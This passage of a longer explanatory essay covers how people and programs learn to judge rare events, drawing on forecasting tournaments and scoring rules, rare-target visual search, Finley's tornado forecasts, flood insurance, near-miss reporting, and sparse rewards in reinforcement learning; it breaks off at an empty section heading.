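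Forecasters were worst calibrated when they were most confident. They were completely certain in 7.8 per cent of forecasts, but these came true only 84 per cent of the time, while forecasts with 95 per cent confidence came true 90 per cent of the time. About one time in six, therefore, an outcome occurred that a certain forecaster had given no chance. Extremely confident forecasts were especially unreliable when made early, with plenty of time left for surprises. On a yes-or-no question, saying 100 per cent when the right figure is 84 adds an average of 0.16², or about 0.026, to the Brier score, which is easy to overlook in an average over dozens of questions. Under the log score, a single wrong forecast made with complete certainty would have made a forecaster's total infinitely bad.

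### Questions between 10 and 90 per cent

IARPA wanted difficult questions, so it rejected any whose outcome it thought less than 10 per cent or more than 90 per cent likely. Tetlock and colleagues explain that a tournament needs questions that some people can answer better than others. Almost everyone would correctly say no if asked whether a nuclear war would kill more than 100 million people tomorrow, so the answers would not separate good forecasters from bad ones.

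The choice was sensible for IARPA's purpose, but it makes the project's success weak evidence about rare outcomes. Some forecasts did approach zero as a deadline drew near, but ruling out an event when only a week remains for it to happen takes little skill at judging small probabilities.

### Why scores teach little about small probabilities

Even if the organisers had included rare events, contestants who wanted a better total would have done best to spend their time on questions with middling probabilities and hardly think about the rare ones. The Brier penalty for misjudgment is the squared difference between the stated probability and the true one, (*p* − *q*)². Being ten points out on a coin toss therefore adds 0.01 to the penalty, while saying zero about a 1 per cent event adds 0.0001. Saying 1 per cent about an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 also adds about 0.0001, although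 the estimate is a hundred times too high.

The feedback is also often misleading. Suppose two forecasters answer 20 independent questions, each about an event with a true probability of 1 per cent. One always says 1 per cent and the other always says zero. There is an 82 per cent chance (0.99²⁰) that none of the events happens, in which case the second forecaster gets a perfect score and wins. With 100 questions, the second forecaster still wins 37 per cent of the time. With 300, the second forecaster wins 20 per cent of the time, because the small gains on 299 questions are then enough to outweigh the loss if one event happens.

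Switching to the log score doesn't make the honest forecaster win much more often, but it makes the dismissive forecaster lose by more when an event occurs. The table shows total scores on 100 questions, each with a true probability of 1 per cent, for a dismissive forecaster who always says 0.01 per cent, an honest one who says 1 per cent and an alarmist who says 4 per cent. Lower Brier scores and log scores closer to zero are better.

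| Events | Chance, per cent | Brier: dismissive | Brier: honest | Brier: alarmist | Log: dismissive | Log: honest | Log: alarmist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.16 | −0.01 | −1.01 | −4.08 |
| 1 | 37 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.08 | −9.22 | −5.60 | −7.26 |
| 2 | 18 | 2.00 | 1.97 | 2.00 | −18.43 | −10.20 | −10.44 |
| 3 | 6 | 3.00 | 2.95 | 2.92 | −27.64 | −14.79 | −13.62 |

In each row, the same forecaster wins under both scoring rules. The honest forecaster wins when one or two events occur, which happens in 55 per cent of tournaments, but loses to the dismissive forecaster when none occur and to the alarmist when three or more do. The two rules differ in the size of the gap. When one event occurs, the dismissive forecaster's Brier score is only about 0.01 worse than the honest forecaster's, which is the penalty for being ten percentage points off on a single coin toss.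 The gap in log score is 3.6, the penalty for being ten points off on nearly 180 coin tosses. In a tournament that mixed rare and ordinary questions, the dismissive forecaster's error would therefore have little effect on the Brier ranking but could decide the log ranking.

The log score also separates the dismissive forecaster from the honest one in fewer questions. The honest forecaster's expected lead reaches twice its standard deviation after about 640 questions under the log score and about 1,600 under the Brier score. However, only about six events are expected in 640 questions, so one or two events, or the organisers' decision on a doubtful case, can change the result.

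*Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) describes a score designed for events such as earthquakes. A forecaster who gives a probability *q* scores 1 − *q* in every period, plus the logarithm of *q* if an earthquake happens. A forecast of one in a million earns almost a full point in a quiet period but loses 13.8 points if there is an earthquake. Raising the forecast to one in ten lowers the regular score by about a tenth and cuts that loss to 2.3. The expected score is highest when *q* is the true probability, so the forecaster has a reason to be honest. Until an earthquake happens, however, the scores are little help in judging who is right, because forecasts of one in a million and one in 100,000 earn scores that differ by only 0.000009 in each quiet period.

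### Prizes, rankings and luck

These scores encourage honest forecasts only if contestants want the best expected score. A prize for first place changes the incentive. In the example with 20 questions, a contestant facing an honest rival should forecast zero even if they believe each event has a 1 per cent chance, because forecasting zero wins 82 per cent of the time.

MacKay saw similar behaviour in football prediction tournaments at the University of York's mathematics department. Near the end, contestants who were behind had reason to exaggerate their forecasts in the hope of winning by luck. MacKay, who was leading the first tournament, protected the lead by giving more cautious forecasts than the calculations supported. These forecasts were almost the same as the bookmakers' odds, which the runner-up had been copying. MacKay won by 0.002 a match, but ruling out luck would have required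 a margin of about 0.02. The department later switched to log scores, and some players who bet everything on one result finished with a score of minus infinity. The Good Judgment Project mostly avoided the incentive to distort forecasts by paying people a fixed sum for taking part all year, though its leaderboards still gave them a reason to care about rank.

The winner of a large tournament may not be among its best forecasters, even if everyone is honest. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated tournaments in which 300 contestants answered 100 questions with true probabilities from 5 to 95 per cent. The contestants' typical errors ranged from zero to 30 percentage points. When two contestants with typical errors of 10 and 15 points were matched against each other, the better one won about three-quarters of the time. Yet in the full simulated tournament, the winner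 was most likely to rank around 100th in accuracy, and the most accurate contestant never won.

The best forecasters all give nearly the true probabilities, so they finish with nearly the same score. Less accurate contestants give more varied forecasts, and there are so many of them that a few will happen to err toward what occurs. Suppose every event is a coin toss and lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster, who always says 50 per cent, scores exactly 25 on 100 questions. Someone who says 40 or 60 per cent at random averages 26, but has about a 15 per cent chance of scoring below 25. A tournament with a hundred such people will usually have several who beat the perfect forecaster.

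The paradox weakened when Aldous simulated tournaments in which even the best contestants were fairly inaccurate. It also depends on errors being independent, but real forecasters read the same news and tend to make the same mistakes. Superforecasters stayed accurate in later seasons instead of falling back towards the average, which is better evidence of skill than a single win. But that test required hundreds of questions about events with mid-range probabilities. For events with a probability of 1 in 1,000, most contestants could complete several seasons without seeing one occur.

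### Judging forecasts after a disaster

Outside tournaments, people seldom look at every forecast and instead ask who predicted the last disaster. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2017) shows that judging forecasts only on extreme outcomes is bound to discredit skilful forecasters when the events are hard to predict.

Suppose ten of 1,000 occasions end in disaster, and nobody can tell in advance which ones are dangerous. An honest forecaster says 1 per cent every time and an alarmist says 50 per cent. On the ten disasters alone, the alarmist has an average Brier score of 0.25 and the honest forecaster 0.98, where lower is better. Over all 1,000 occasions, the alarmist still scores 0.25, but the honest forecaster scores 0.0099. An inquiry that examined only the disasters would wrongly judge the alarmist to be the better forecaster. Forecasters who expect such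 an inquiry would have to overstate the risk to protect their reputations.

The usual scores still work if the evaluator selects occasions using information available beforehand, for example by examining every occasion on which any forecaster gave a disaster more than a 5 per cent chance. This selection includes false alarms but misses disasters that no forecaster rated above 5 per cent, so it can supplement the full record but not replace it.

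In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) reject scores that would reward forecasters for overestimating the risk of catastrophe, which some people consider a safer mistake than underestimating it. They want forecasters to give unbiased probabilities and policymakers to decide afterwards how much weight to put on each kind of error. They argue that if policymakers ignore every risk below 1 per cent, researchers should explain why small risks matter rather than inflate the numbers.

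### Taleb and Tetlock on tail risks

In 2022 the risk analyst Nassim Taleb and colleagues called the superforecasting programme a "masquerade". They objected to using "sports-like" tournaments to estimate the chances of extreme losses when more rigorous methods, such as extreme value theory, were available. They favour precaution where harm can multiply through a whole system, as in a pandemic. In their view, small improvements in forecasting ordinary questions do little for people who remain exposed to a catastrophe that the forecasters missed.

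Part of the difficulty is that a yes-or-no question doesn't measure how bad an event will be. Two threats could each have a 1 per cent chance of killing more than 1,000 people, with death tolls above that threshold following Pareto distributions with exponents of 3 and 1.14. The average toll above the threshold would be 1,500 deaths for the first threat and about 8,100 for the second. A forecaster could correctly give 1 per cent for both without knowing that the second would, on average, kill more than five times as many people if the threshold were passed.

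Tetlock and colleagues replied that their programme was meant to improve intelligence analysts' answers to questions that would soon be resolved, not to measure tail risks. Such answers can be useful even to people worried about catastrophe, since a small naval clash, for example, may be an early sign of a larger war. They also argued that precaution requires probabilities. People can imagine disasters from almost any technology, including genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider, and a government cannot prepare fully for them all. To decide which dangers to take seriously, it must at least tacitly judge how likely they are.

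They conceded, though, that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit of their methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer. Nobody had tested whether superforecasters could adapt to tail risks, so neither side knew how rare events had to be before the benefit disappeared.

Their own figures suggest how hard the task would be. The figures compare forecasters by how many false alarms they raise to catch a given share of real events. A superforecaster who catches half of the real events raises a false alarm on roughly 16 per cent of occasions when no event occurs, compared with roughly 31 per cent for an ordinary forecaster. If the same accuracy held for an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000, about one in 320 of the superforecaster's alarms would be real, against one in 620 of the ordinary forecaster's. The superforecaster's alarms would be almost twice as likely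 to be real, but a government would still have to respond to hundreds of false alarms for each real one.

Tetlock and colleagues are right that taking precautions requires some judgment of probability. But Taleb's side has the stronger case that people can't learn that probability from tournaments.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on catastrophic risks with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on artificial intelligence, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. They answered 172 questions, some about the next two years and others about the rest of the century. Participants first made private forecasts and then debated them online, with rewards for persuasive explanations and for predicting other participants' forecasts.

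By the end of the tournament, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 per cent and the median superforecaster put it at 1 per cent, according to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, their estimates were 20 and 9 per cent. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer.

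Thirty-eight of the shorter-term questions had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. Individual participants did not beat either of two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of all their forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

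The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. The no-change rule is close to always giving such events a probability of zero, a strategy that often wins when there are so few questions. Its success therefore does not show that the participants' small probabilities were too high.

In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a result to which superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent. This one result cannot prove the superforecasters wrong, but they also gave lower probabilities than the experts to the results that AI systems achieved on three other tests, which covered mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Across all four, superforecasters gave the actual outcome an average chance of 9.7 per cent and experts 24.6 per cent.

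The four results are not independent, because all of them reflect faster AI progress than either group expected. If they were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters', so the actual evidence is weaker than that ratio suggests. The experts were not more accurate on every subject. Both groups underestimated the 2024 cost of green hydrogen, and the experts underestimated it by more.

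People who were accurate on the resolved questions were no more or less worried about long-term risks than the others. This may be partly because superforecasters and experts had agreed on many short-term questions despite disagreeing strongly about extinction, as Forecasting Research Institute and Morris (2023) explain in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*. The outcomes of those questions therefore provide little evidence about which group is right about extinction.

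*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an interview with the institute's research director, describes a follow-up project with 22 people. Some of them put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 25 per cent, and the others put it at about 0.1 per cent. They looked for questions about events before 2030 whose answers would change their minds. By their own estimates, the best question they found would close only about one percentage point of the gap. Both groups can therefore expect to remain nearly as far apart after years of outcome feedback.

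### How the response scale changes small probabilities

Very small probability estimates are also hard to interpret. The institute asked several hundred members of the public the same questions about extinction by 2100. Their median answers were 5 per cent for any cause and 2 per cent for AI, between the superforecasters' figures and the experts'. Researchers then showed the same people a list of eight or ten unlikely events with their true probabilities and asked again. The median answers fell to one in 15 million for any cause and one in 30 million for AI.

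Both estimates had dropped by a factor of more than half a million, although nobody had learned anything new about the threats. The second version also used odds instead of percentages, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from the list. When the researchers removed the lowest probabilities from the list, several people chose the lowest one that remained. They seem to have meant "extremely unlikely" and taken the number from whatever scale they were given. We therefore can't determine from either version of the survey how large they thought the risk was.

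Researchers had not repeated this test with superforecasters or experts by the time of Karger's interview. People who work with probabilities every day may be less easily swayed, and many experts had firm views before the tournament began. But even an effect a thousand times smaller would change their estimates by a factor of several hundred, far more than the sixfold difference between the two groups' medians for extinction.

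### Testing ways to elicit small probabilities

Researchers can look for ways to improve such estimates by asking about rare events whose frequency is already known, putting the question in different ways, and seeing which produces the most accurate answers. Karger gave the example of deaths from lightning or falling refrigerators, which are rare for any one person but common enough in a large population to count. Pavel Atanasov was leading an experiment of this kind in 2024. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some methods worked better than others, but Karger did not yet know whether the finding would hold up. When the institute later reported on the 38 resolved questions, it still listed methods for improving low-probability forecasts as future work.

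A method that passes this test may still fail when people estimate the risk of extinction. It might help people express a frequency they roughly know, but nobody knows a frequency for human extinction. The institute has also proposed tests in simulated worlds, where researchers set the true probability and can run as many trials as they like. These tests would show whether people can distinguish one in 100,000 from one in 100 million, but not whether the simulation resembles the real threat.

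Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock proposed replacing some of the missing outcomes with other people's judgments. In their method, reciprocal scoring, two teams of skilled forecasters each predict the other team's median forecast. The teams can learn their scores within days, even on a question about 2100. The method can reduce careless or erratic answers, but if both teams share the same mistake, each will score well for predicting it. In the 2022 tournament, the people who best predicted others' views gave lower estimates of catastrophic risk, but no outcome yet shows whether those estimates were more accurate.

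### AI forecasters

AI systems can answer many more questions than a human panel, so they could build a record of rare events much faster. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI models had matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, an ongoing test of forecasting skill. One system ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets. Good Judgment, the superforecasters' organisation, objected that the human scores came from a single round in July 2024 (*The copier line*).

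Average scores on such a test can be good despite large errors at the extremes, for the same reasons as with people. To check whether events that an AI system rates at 1 in 1,000 happen that often, with a relative error of 10 per cent, researchers would need to collect about 100,000 independent forecasts at that level and wait for the outcomes.

Developers of forecasting systems have found a way to limit the damage from these errors without measuring them. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, recommends combining several forecasts, adjusting them in light of past results, and capping them at a set distance from 0 and 100 per cent. A cap prevents an extreme log-score penalty when an event judged impossible occurs. But a system with a floor of 1 per cent gives the same forecast for a danger of 1 in 100 as for one of 1 in 100,000.

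## Evidence from screeners, weather forecasters, flood insurance and near misses

Forecasting tournaments mostly left out rare events, but some jobs consist almost entirely of looking for them. A radiologist who reads screening mammograms finds cancer in roughly three women per thousand, and an airport screener may pass thousands of bags for each one containing a weapon. Both judge far more cases than any tournament contestant. Whether this practice helps them depends largely on what they find out after each judgment.

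### Why searchers miss rare targets

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to search pictures somewhat like those that baggage screeners view, and gave them feedback on their answers. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one in a hundred did (reported in Fleck and Mitroff, 2007, *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*). In 2007 Wolfe and other colleagues tested searches for guns and knives in simulated X-rays of luggage, and misses again rose considerably when the share of bags with a weapon fell from 50 to 2 per cent. In a talk covered by WBUR (2011), a Boston radio station, Wolfe said that a typical searcher misses about four of 20 weapons hidden among 40 bags, but eight or nine when the same 20 are hidden among 1,000.

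Searchers give up sooner when targets are rare, and they also demand stronger evidence before they report one. A simple model shows why feedback encourages the second change. Suppose that each bag gives the searcher an impression of danger. Its strength follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for harmless bags and on 3 for bags with a weapon. The searcher reports a weapon whenever the impression exceeds a threshold. If a share *p* of bags contain weapons, the threshold that gives the fewest errors is

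1.5 + ln((1 − *p*)/*p*)/3

The best threshold is 1.5 when half the bags contain a weapon, and the searcher then misses 7 per cent of weapons. If one bag in a hundred contains a weapon, the best threshold rises to 3.03 and the searcher misses 51 per cent of weapons. The table shows the expected errors in 1,000 bags, ten of which contain a weapon.

| Threshold | Weapons missed | False alarms | Total errors |
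|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.7 | 66 | 67 |
| 2.67 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 7.4 |
| 3.03 | 5.1 | 1.2 | 6.3 |
| Never report a weapon | 10 | 0 | 10 |

A searcher who starts with a threshold of 1.5 and gets feedback on every bag will see about a hundred false alarms for each miss, and will sensibly become more reluctant to report a weapon. After that, nearly all the feedback confirms that "nothing there" was right. The searcher has learned well, but from a count in which a missed gun is no worse than an unnecessary bag search. For 1.5 to be the best threshold, a miss would have to count as much as 99 false alarms.

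Real searchers use a lower threshold than the one that minimises errors. *False Feedback Increases Detection of Low-Prevalence Targets in Visual Search* (2012) suggests that they try to keep the numbers of misses and false alarms about equal. In the model, that means a threshold of 2.67 and a miss rate of 37 per cent, which is closer to the 30 per cent that Wolfe found.

Experiments that remove the feedback support this account. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, had 51 people judge whether coloured dots were blue, and cut the share of blue dots from 50 to 10 per cent without warning. People then called fewer dots blue if they got feedback after each answer, but more if they got none, perhaps because they noticed how often they were saying no and tried to compensate. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence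 induced concept change*, found a similar contrast when people searched for a letter T among Ls. The 106 people given feedback missed more targets when these became rarer, while the 98 given none showed no reliable change in misses but raised more false alarms.

The effect also occurs without feedback. Fleck and Mitroff gave none, and volunteers still missed 10 per cent of targets when half the pictures contained one, 19 per cent when a tenth did and 31 per cent when a fiftieth did. An on-screen notice told volunteers whether targets would be common or rare, which may have had the same influence as feedback.

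Many of these misses were hasty key presses. Another ten volunteers could press a key to reverse their previous answer, and their miss rates were only 4, 10 and 10 per cent. They had evidently noticed many of the targets just after answering. The volunteers' searches took less than three seconds on average, whereas a radiologist spends 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, so haste probably explains little of what radiologists miss. Wandering attention may explain more. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) blame it for most misses in their experiment with 60 people.

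### Making rare targets seem common

Wolfe and colleagues tried several remedies in 2007, including forcing people to slow down, and one worked. Partway through a long search for rare weapons, they inserted a burst of trials in which half the bags contained a weapon, and after each of these trials the screen showed where any weapon had been. Searchers then missed fewer weapons on the ordinary trials, where they got no feedback.

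Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, repeated the test with 102 students and found that scattering the extra trials through the session worked as well as bunching them. In a further experiment, students looked for two different letters, one of which appeared in 80 per cent of the extra trials. The students found that letter 79 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent in a session without extra trials. The change from 67 to 70 per cent for the other letter could easily be chance. The extra trials helped with the common letter even when the students got no feedback on those trials. Becker and colleagues conclude that the extra trials help mainly by making a target seem more frequent than it is.

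Giving people a false report of their own errors can have a similar effect. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, asked untrained volunteers to look for cancers in mammograms, 4 per cent of which contained one. They falsely told some volunteers that they were missing about 40 per cent of cancers when most people missed 20 per cent. This group missed fewer cancers than people who got no feedback but raised more false alarms. Their ability to tell mammograms with cancer from those without had not changed.

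Many countries require airports to use a version of the burst. Threat Image Projection software adds a fictitious weapon to the X-ray of a real bag and notifies screeners as soon as they spot it. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports with the system detected more threats than airports without it, but the performance data are classified. The results with two letters suggest that the system will do little to help screeners find weapons unlike those in its image library. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that adding known cases did not lead to more cancers being detected than having two people read each scan.

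### Tests on professionals

For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 old mammograms, 50 of them showing cancer, to the normal caseload of a 14-person hospital radiology practice over nine months. This raised the share of cancers only from about 0.3 to 1 per cent, and no radiologist reported noticing. Each added case went to one radiologist, and the practice missed 15 of the 50 cancers (30 per cent). Nine months later, six of the radiologists read the same 100 cases in a single session and missed 12 per cent of the cancers on average. All six found seven of the 15 that the practice had missed.

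The two readings differed in more than the frequency of cancer. In the second, the radiologists knew that they were in a study and that half the cases might well be positive, and no patient depended on the answer. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, which would make the true effect larger, but the design cannot rule out effects from other differences between clinic and laboratory.

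Some studies have found no such effect. In a 2003 laboratory study, David Gur and colleagues varied how often disease appeared and found no change in how well radiologists distinguished diseased from healthy cases. That result is compatible with a shift in threshold, and a later analysis of the same data found that the radiologists' confidence ratings had changed. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* (2013) is harder to reconcile with Wolfe's results, because even novices were no more likely to miss a target when targets were rare. The task may have been too easy to show a difference.

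Laboratory experiments seldom include targets rarer than one in a hundred, because few volunteers will sit through enough trials. A phone game called *Airport Scanner* produced far more trials. Players found 92 per cent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players had nothing at stake, and they may also have found the rarest items harder to recognise because they had seldom seen them.

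Professional screeners have a further handicap because, unlike most laboratory volunteers, they rarely learn about the weapons they miss. Nobody opens the bags they clear, but searches of the bags they stop reveal almost all their false alarms.

### Why rain is easier to forecast than tornadoes

Weather forecasters learn whether it rained regardless of what they predicted, usually by the next day, so they find out about both missed rain and false alarms. They also see many similar cases, and they cannot affect the result. In 1977, Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler examined rain forecasts from Chicago and found that the stated probabilities closely matched the observed frequencies. The match was much closer than in the 85 forecasts that Brier had checked in 1950.

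Checking a forecast of 30 per cent to within a tenth of its value takes about 230 such forecasts, which a busy forecasting office can collect fairly quickly. Checking a forecast of 1 per cent equally closely takes 9,900. In 1982 Murphy and Winkler reported an experiment in which severe-storm specialists gave probabilities for tornadoes. The specialists showed some skill but tended to state probabilities that were too high. They knew the weather well, but they had little practice in estimating tornado probabilities and few tornadoes to check their estimates against.

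People can also learn the wrong lesson from the way forecasts of rare events are scored. In the spring of 1884 John Park Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued 2,803 forecasts of whether tornadoes would strike districts east of the Rocky Mountains.

| | Tornado occurred | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 |
| Finley forecast none | 23 | 2,680 |

Finley was right 2,708 times, or 96.6 per cent of the time. The geologist Grove Karl Gilbert soon pointed out that someone who always forecast "no tornado" would have been right 98.2 per cent of the time. Gilbert proposed leaving out the correct forecasts of "no tornado" and dividing the number of correctly forecast tornadoes by the number of occasions when a tornado was forecast, observed or both. On this measure Finley scores 28/123, or 23 per cent, and someone who never forecasts a tornado scores zero.

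Finley's forecasts contained useful information. Tornadoes followed 28 per cent of the warnings but only 0.85 per cent of the other forecasts, so they were about 33 times as likely after a warning. But a flat yes or no amounts to a probability of 100 per cent or zero. Scored that way, Finley's average Brier score is 0.034, against 0.018 for always saying no (lower is better). If Finley had said 28 per cent instead of yes and 0.85 per cent instead of no, the score would have been 0.015. Nobody knew those percentages until the season was over, but a forecaster who recorded them could have used them the following year. Looking only at the percentage of correct forecasts would instead have taught the forecaster to stop issuing warnings.

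### Flood insurance and old floods

American homeowners have to decide every year whether to insure against floods, which may come decades apart. Gallagher (2014), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, tracked how many people bought flood insurance after large regional floods between 1990 and 2007. In flooded communities, the number of policies per person was 8 per cent above its earlier level in the year of the flood and 9 per cent above it a year later. Even at this peak, most households had not changed their minds. The number then declined, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer detect any effect. *What Drives Households to Buy Flood Insurance?* (2014) found a similarly brief rise in Georgia.

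The price of insurance doesn't explain the pattern, because the federal government sets the rates and doesn't raise them for a house that has flooded. The amount of damage doesn't seem to matter either, since floods that caused little damage had about the same effect as those that caused a lot. News coverage seems to matter. Communities that stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded one showed an increase about a third as large as the flooded community's, and this smaller increase lasted six years. It was just as large when the two communities had very different flood histories, although the flood was then weaker evidence of the dry community's own risk.

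Some reaction to a flood is rational, but it should fade slowly if a homeowner uses the whole record. Under the beta model described earlier, each flood permanently adds one event to the record, so after 50 years of data it raises the estimated annual probability by about 1/51. Nine years later it still contributes 1/60, a fall of only about 15 per cent, but by then the effect on insurance had disappeared. In Gallagher's simulations, learners who used all the floods since 1958 could not reproduce this pattern. Learners who gave recent floods more weight fitted it much better, as recency models do for some choices in the laboratory.

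The extra weight on recent floods may come from forgetting, or from people moving house, because newcomers know only the floods that have happened since they arrived. The evidence on moving is mixed. Take-up fell back faster in communities with growing populations, as it should if newcomers are responsible, but counties with high migration did not react more strongly to a new flood. Gallagher's data count policies by community, so they can't distinguish between the same people dropping their insurance and new owners never buying it. Homeowners would also have good reason to discount old floods if they believed the risk was changing, but the official flood maps had barely changed, and Gallagher found no sign that a flood in one year affected the chance of another in the next.

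Homeowners who decline flood insurance are not necessarily making a mistake, since most of them would pay premiums 30 to 40 per cent above their expected damage. Buying it after a flood and then dropping it is harder to justify when neither the risk nor the price has changed. Information about the risk was available throughout, in flood maps that communities must display. In a shorter article, Gallagher contrasts this behaviour with a study of a cancer cluster, in which people did react like a learner using all the evidence. Those cancer cases all occurred within three years, while a community's floods are spread over decades.

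### Learning from near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Near misses are more common than accidents, so they offer a way around the shortage of data. The probability of an accident is the product of two others:

P(accident) = P(dangerous event) × P(accident, given a dangerous event)

Suppose that a dangerous event occurs on one flight in 10,000 and that one in 100 such events ends in an accident. A million flights will produce about 100 dangerous events but only one accident. The airline can then estimate the rate of dangerous events to within about 10 per cent, and a doubling of that rate will be obvious long before it can be detected from accidents. The chance that a dangerous event ends in an accident remains uncertain, because by the rule of three, 100 dangerous events without an accident show only that this chance is below about 3 per cent.

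Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, argue that managers fail to learn from near misses because they treat them as successes when the outcome is good. In one of their experiments, participants had to decide whether to drive a simulated Mars rover through bad weather. Everyone saw the same data on failures, but the group that also read a paragraph about near misses made riskier choices. NASA's managers had reacted similarly when foam broke off the space shuttle's fuel tank on many flights without causing a disaster. They came to regard it as a maintenance problem, until a piece fatally damaged *Columbia* in 2003.

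Near misses are somewhat reassuring. If half of all dangerous events ended in accidents, the chance of escaping five in a row would be only 3 per cent, so five escapes are good evidence that the proportion is lower. But near misses also show that dangerous events are happening, perhaps more often than anyone thought. According to a research-based article published by AIHA, an American association for workplace health specialists, most people find near misses reassuring, and almost no one except safety professionals routinely sees them as warnings.

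Aviation has a system for passing on such warnings. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn those of other airlines. In 1976 the US aviation regulator set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System and had NASA run it, so that pilots and controllers would not have to report their mistakes to the body that could punish them. NASA removes names from the reports, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days.

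Confidential reports add the explanation that outcome feedback lacks, because a pilot can describe what went wrong and why. They also let specialists interpret the event, instead of the crew who avoided an accident. But they cannot supply the frequencies in the formula above, because people choose what to report and nobody knows how many similar events go unreported. If reports of an error double, pilots may be making it twice as often, or a recent accident may have persuaded more of them to report it. Incident records for AI systems have the same problem.

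## Reinforcement learning with rare rewards and rare penalties

In reinforcement learning, a computer program takes actions in a game, a simulation or a conversation, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely. It gets no explanation of the kind a pilot's report can give. Developers can supply this feedback millions of times, but the program can still behave badly when the important reward or penalty is rare.

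### Two ways of learning from reward

The simplest method keeps an average of the rewards that each action has earned. After the *n*th try of an action, which earns reward *R*, the average becomes

*Q*(new) = *Q*(old) + (*R* − *Q*(old))/*n*

If an action has averaged 2 points over nine tries and then earns 12, its average rises by a tenth of the difference, to 3. The program mostly chooses the action with the highest average. Replacing 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of tries, with a constant makes recent results count for more than older ones. Spektor and Wulff fitted the resulting running value to people's choices.

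Policy gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly. If an action earns more than some baseline, such as the average reward, the program makes it more likely, and if it earns less, the program makes it less likely. Consider a program that takes a certain action with probability *p*, earning *r*₁ when it does and *r*₀ when it doesn't. The method changes the log-odds of the action, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), in proportion to their effect on the expected reward, which is

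*p*(1 − *p*)(*r*₁ − *r*₀)

When *p* is 50 per cent, this is a quarter of the difference in reward. When *p* is 0.1 per cent, it is about a thousandth of the difference, so training has little effect on actions the program rarely takes. Suppose the action is a failure that reduces the reward by 1 point, and each update changes the log-odds by exactly the amount in the formula. Cutting the failure rate from 1 to 0.1 per cent takes about 900 updates, and cutting it to 0.01 per cent takes another 9,000. This calculation uses exact averages, but a real program has to estimate them from samples, most of which contain no failure.

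### Rewards that trial and error seldom finds

If a program earns a reward only after 20 correct moves in a row, with two options each time, random play succeeds about once in a million tries (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). Until the first success, every reward is zero, so the average reward for each move stays the same and the policy gradient is also zero. Once the program starts to improve, it learns much faster because rewards become more frequent. If the chance of each correct move rises from 50 to 60 per cent, the program completes the sequence about once in 27,000 tries, and at 70 per cent, about once in 1,250.

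The Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* became a standard test of learning from rare rewards. To earn the first reward, a player has to climb down a ladder, jump onto a pole and then a platform, climb down another ladder, avoid an enemy and climb a third ladder to a key. DQN, a program that uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action, still scored zero after 200 million frames, according to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Researchers made some progress by giving programs a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. *Go-Explore* (2019) reports that the best earlier algorithms averaged around 11,500 points. It introduced a program that averaged 43,763 without any special knowledge of the game and 666,474 with some. *First return, then explore* (2020) reports that Go-Explore can far exceed the human record of 1.2 million.

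Go-Explore saves the situations it has reached, returns to a promising one and explores from there. If a wrong move ends the game in the example with 20 moves, a program that can resume from its furthest point needs two tries per move on average, or about 40 in all. But it must be able to recognise a new situation and get back to it. The original version of Go-Explore could get back by resetting the game to a saved state, which is impossible on a real road or with a real patient.

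### Why unanimous groups teach nothing

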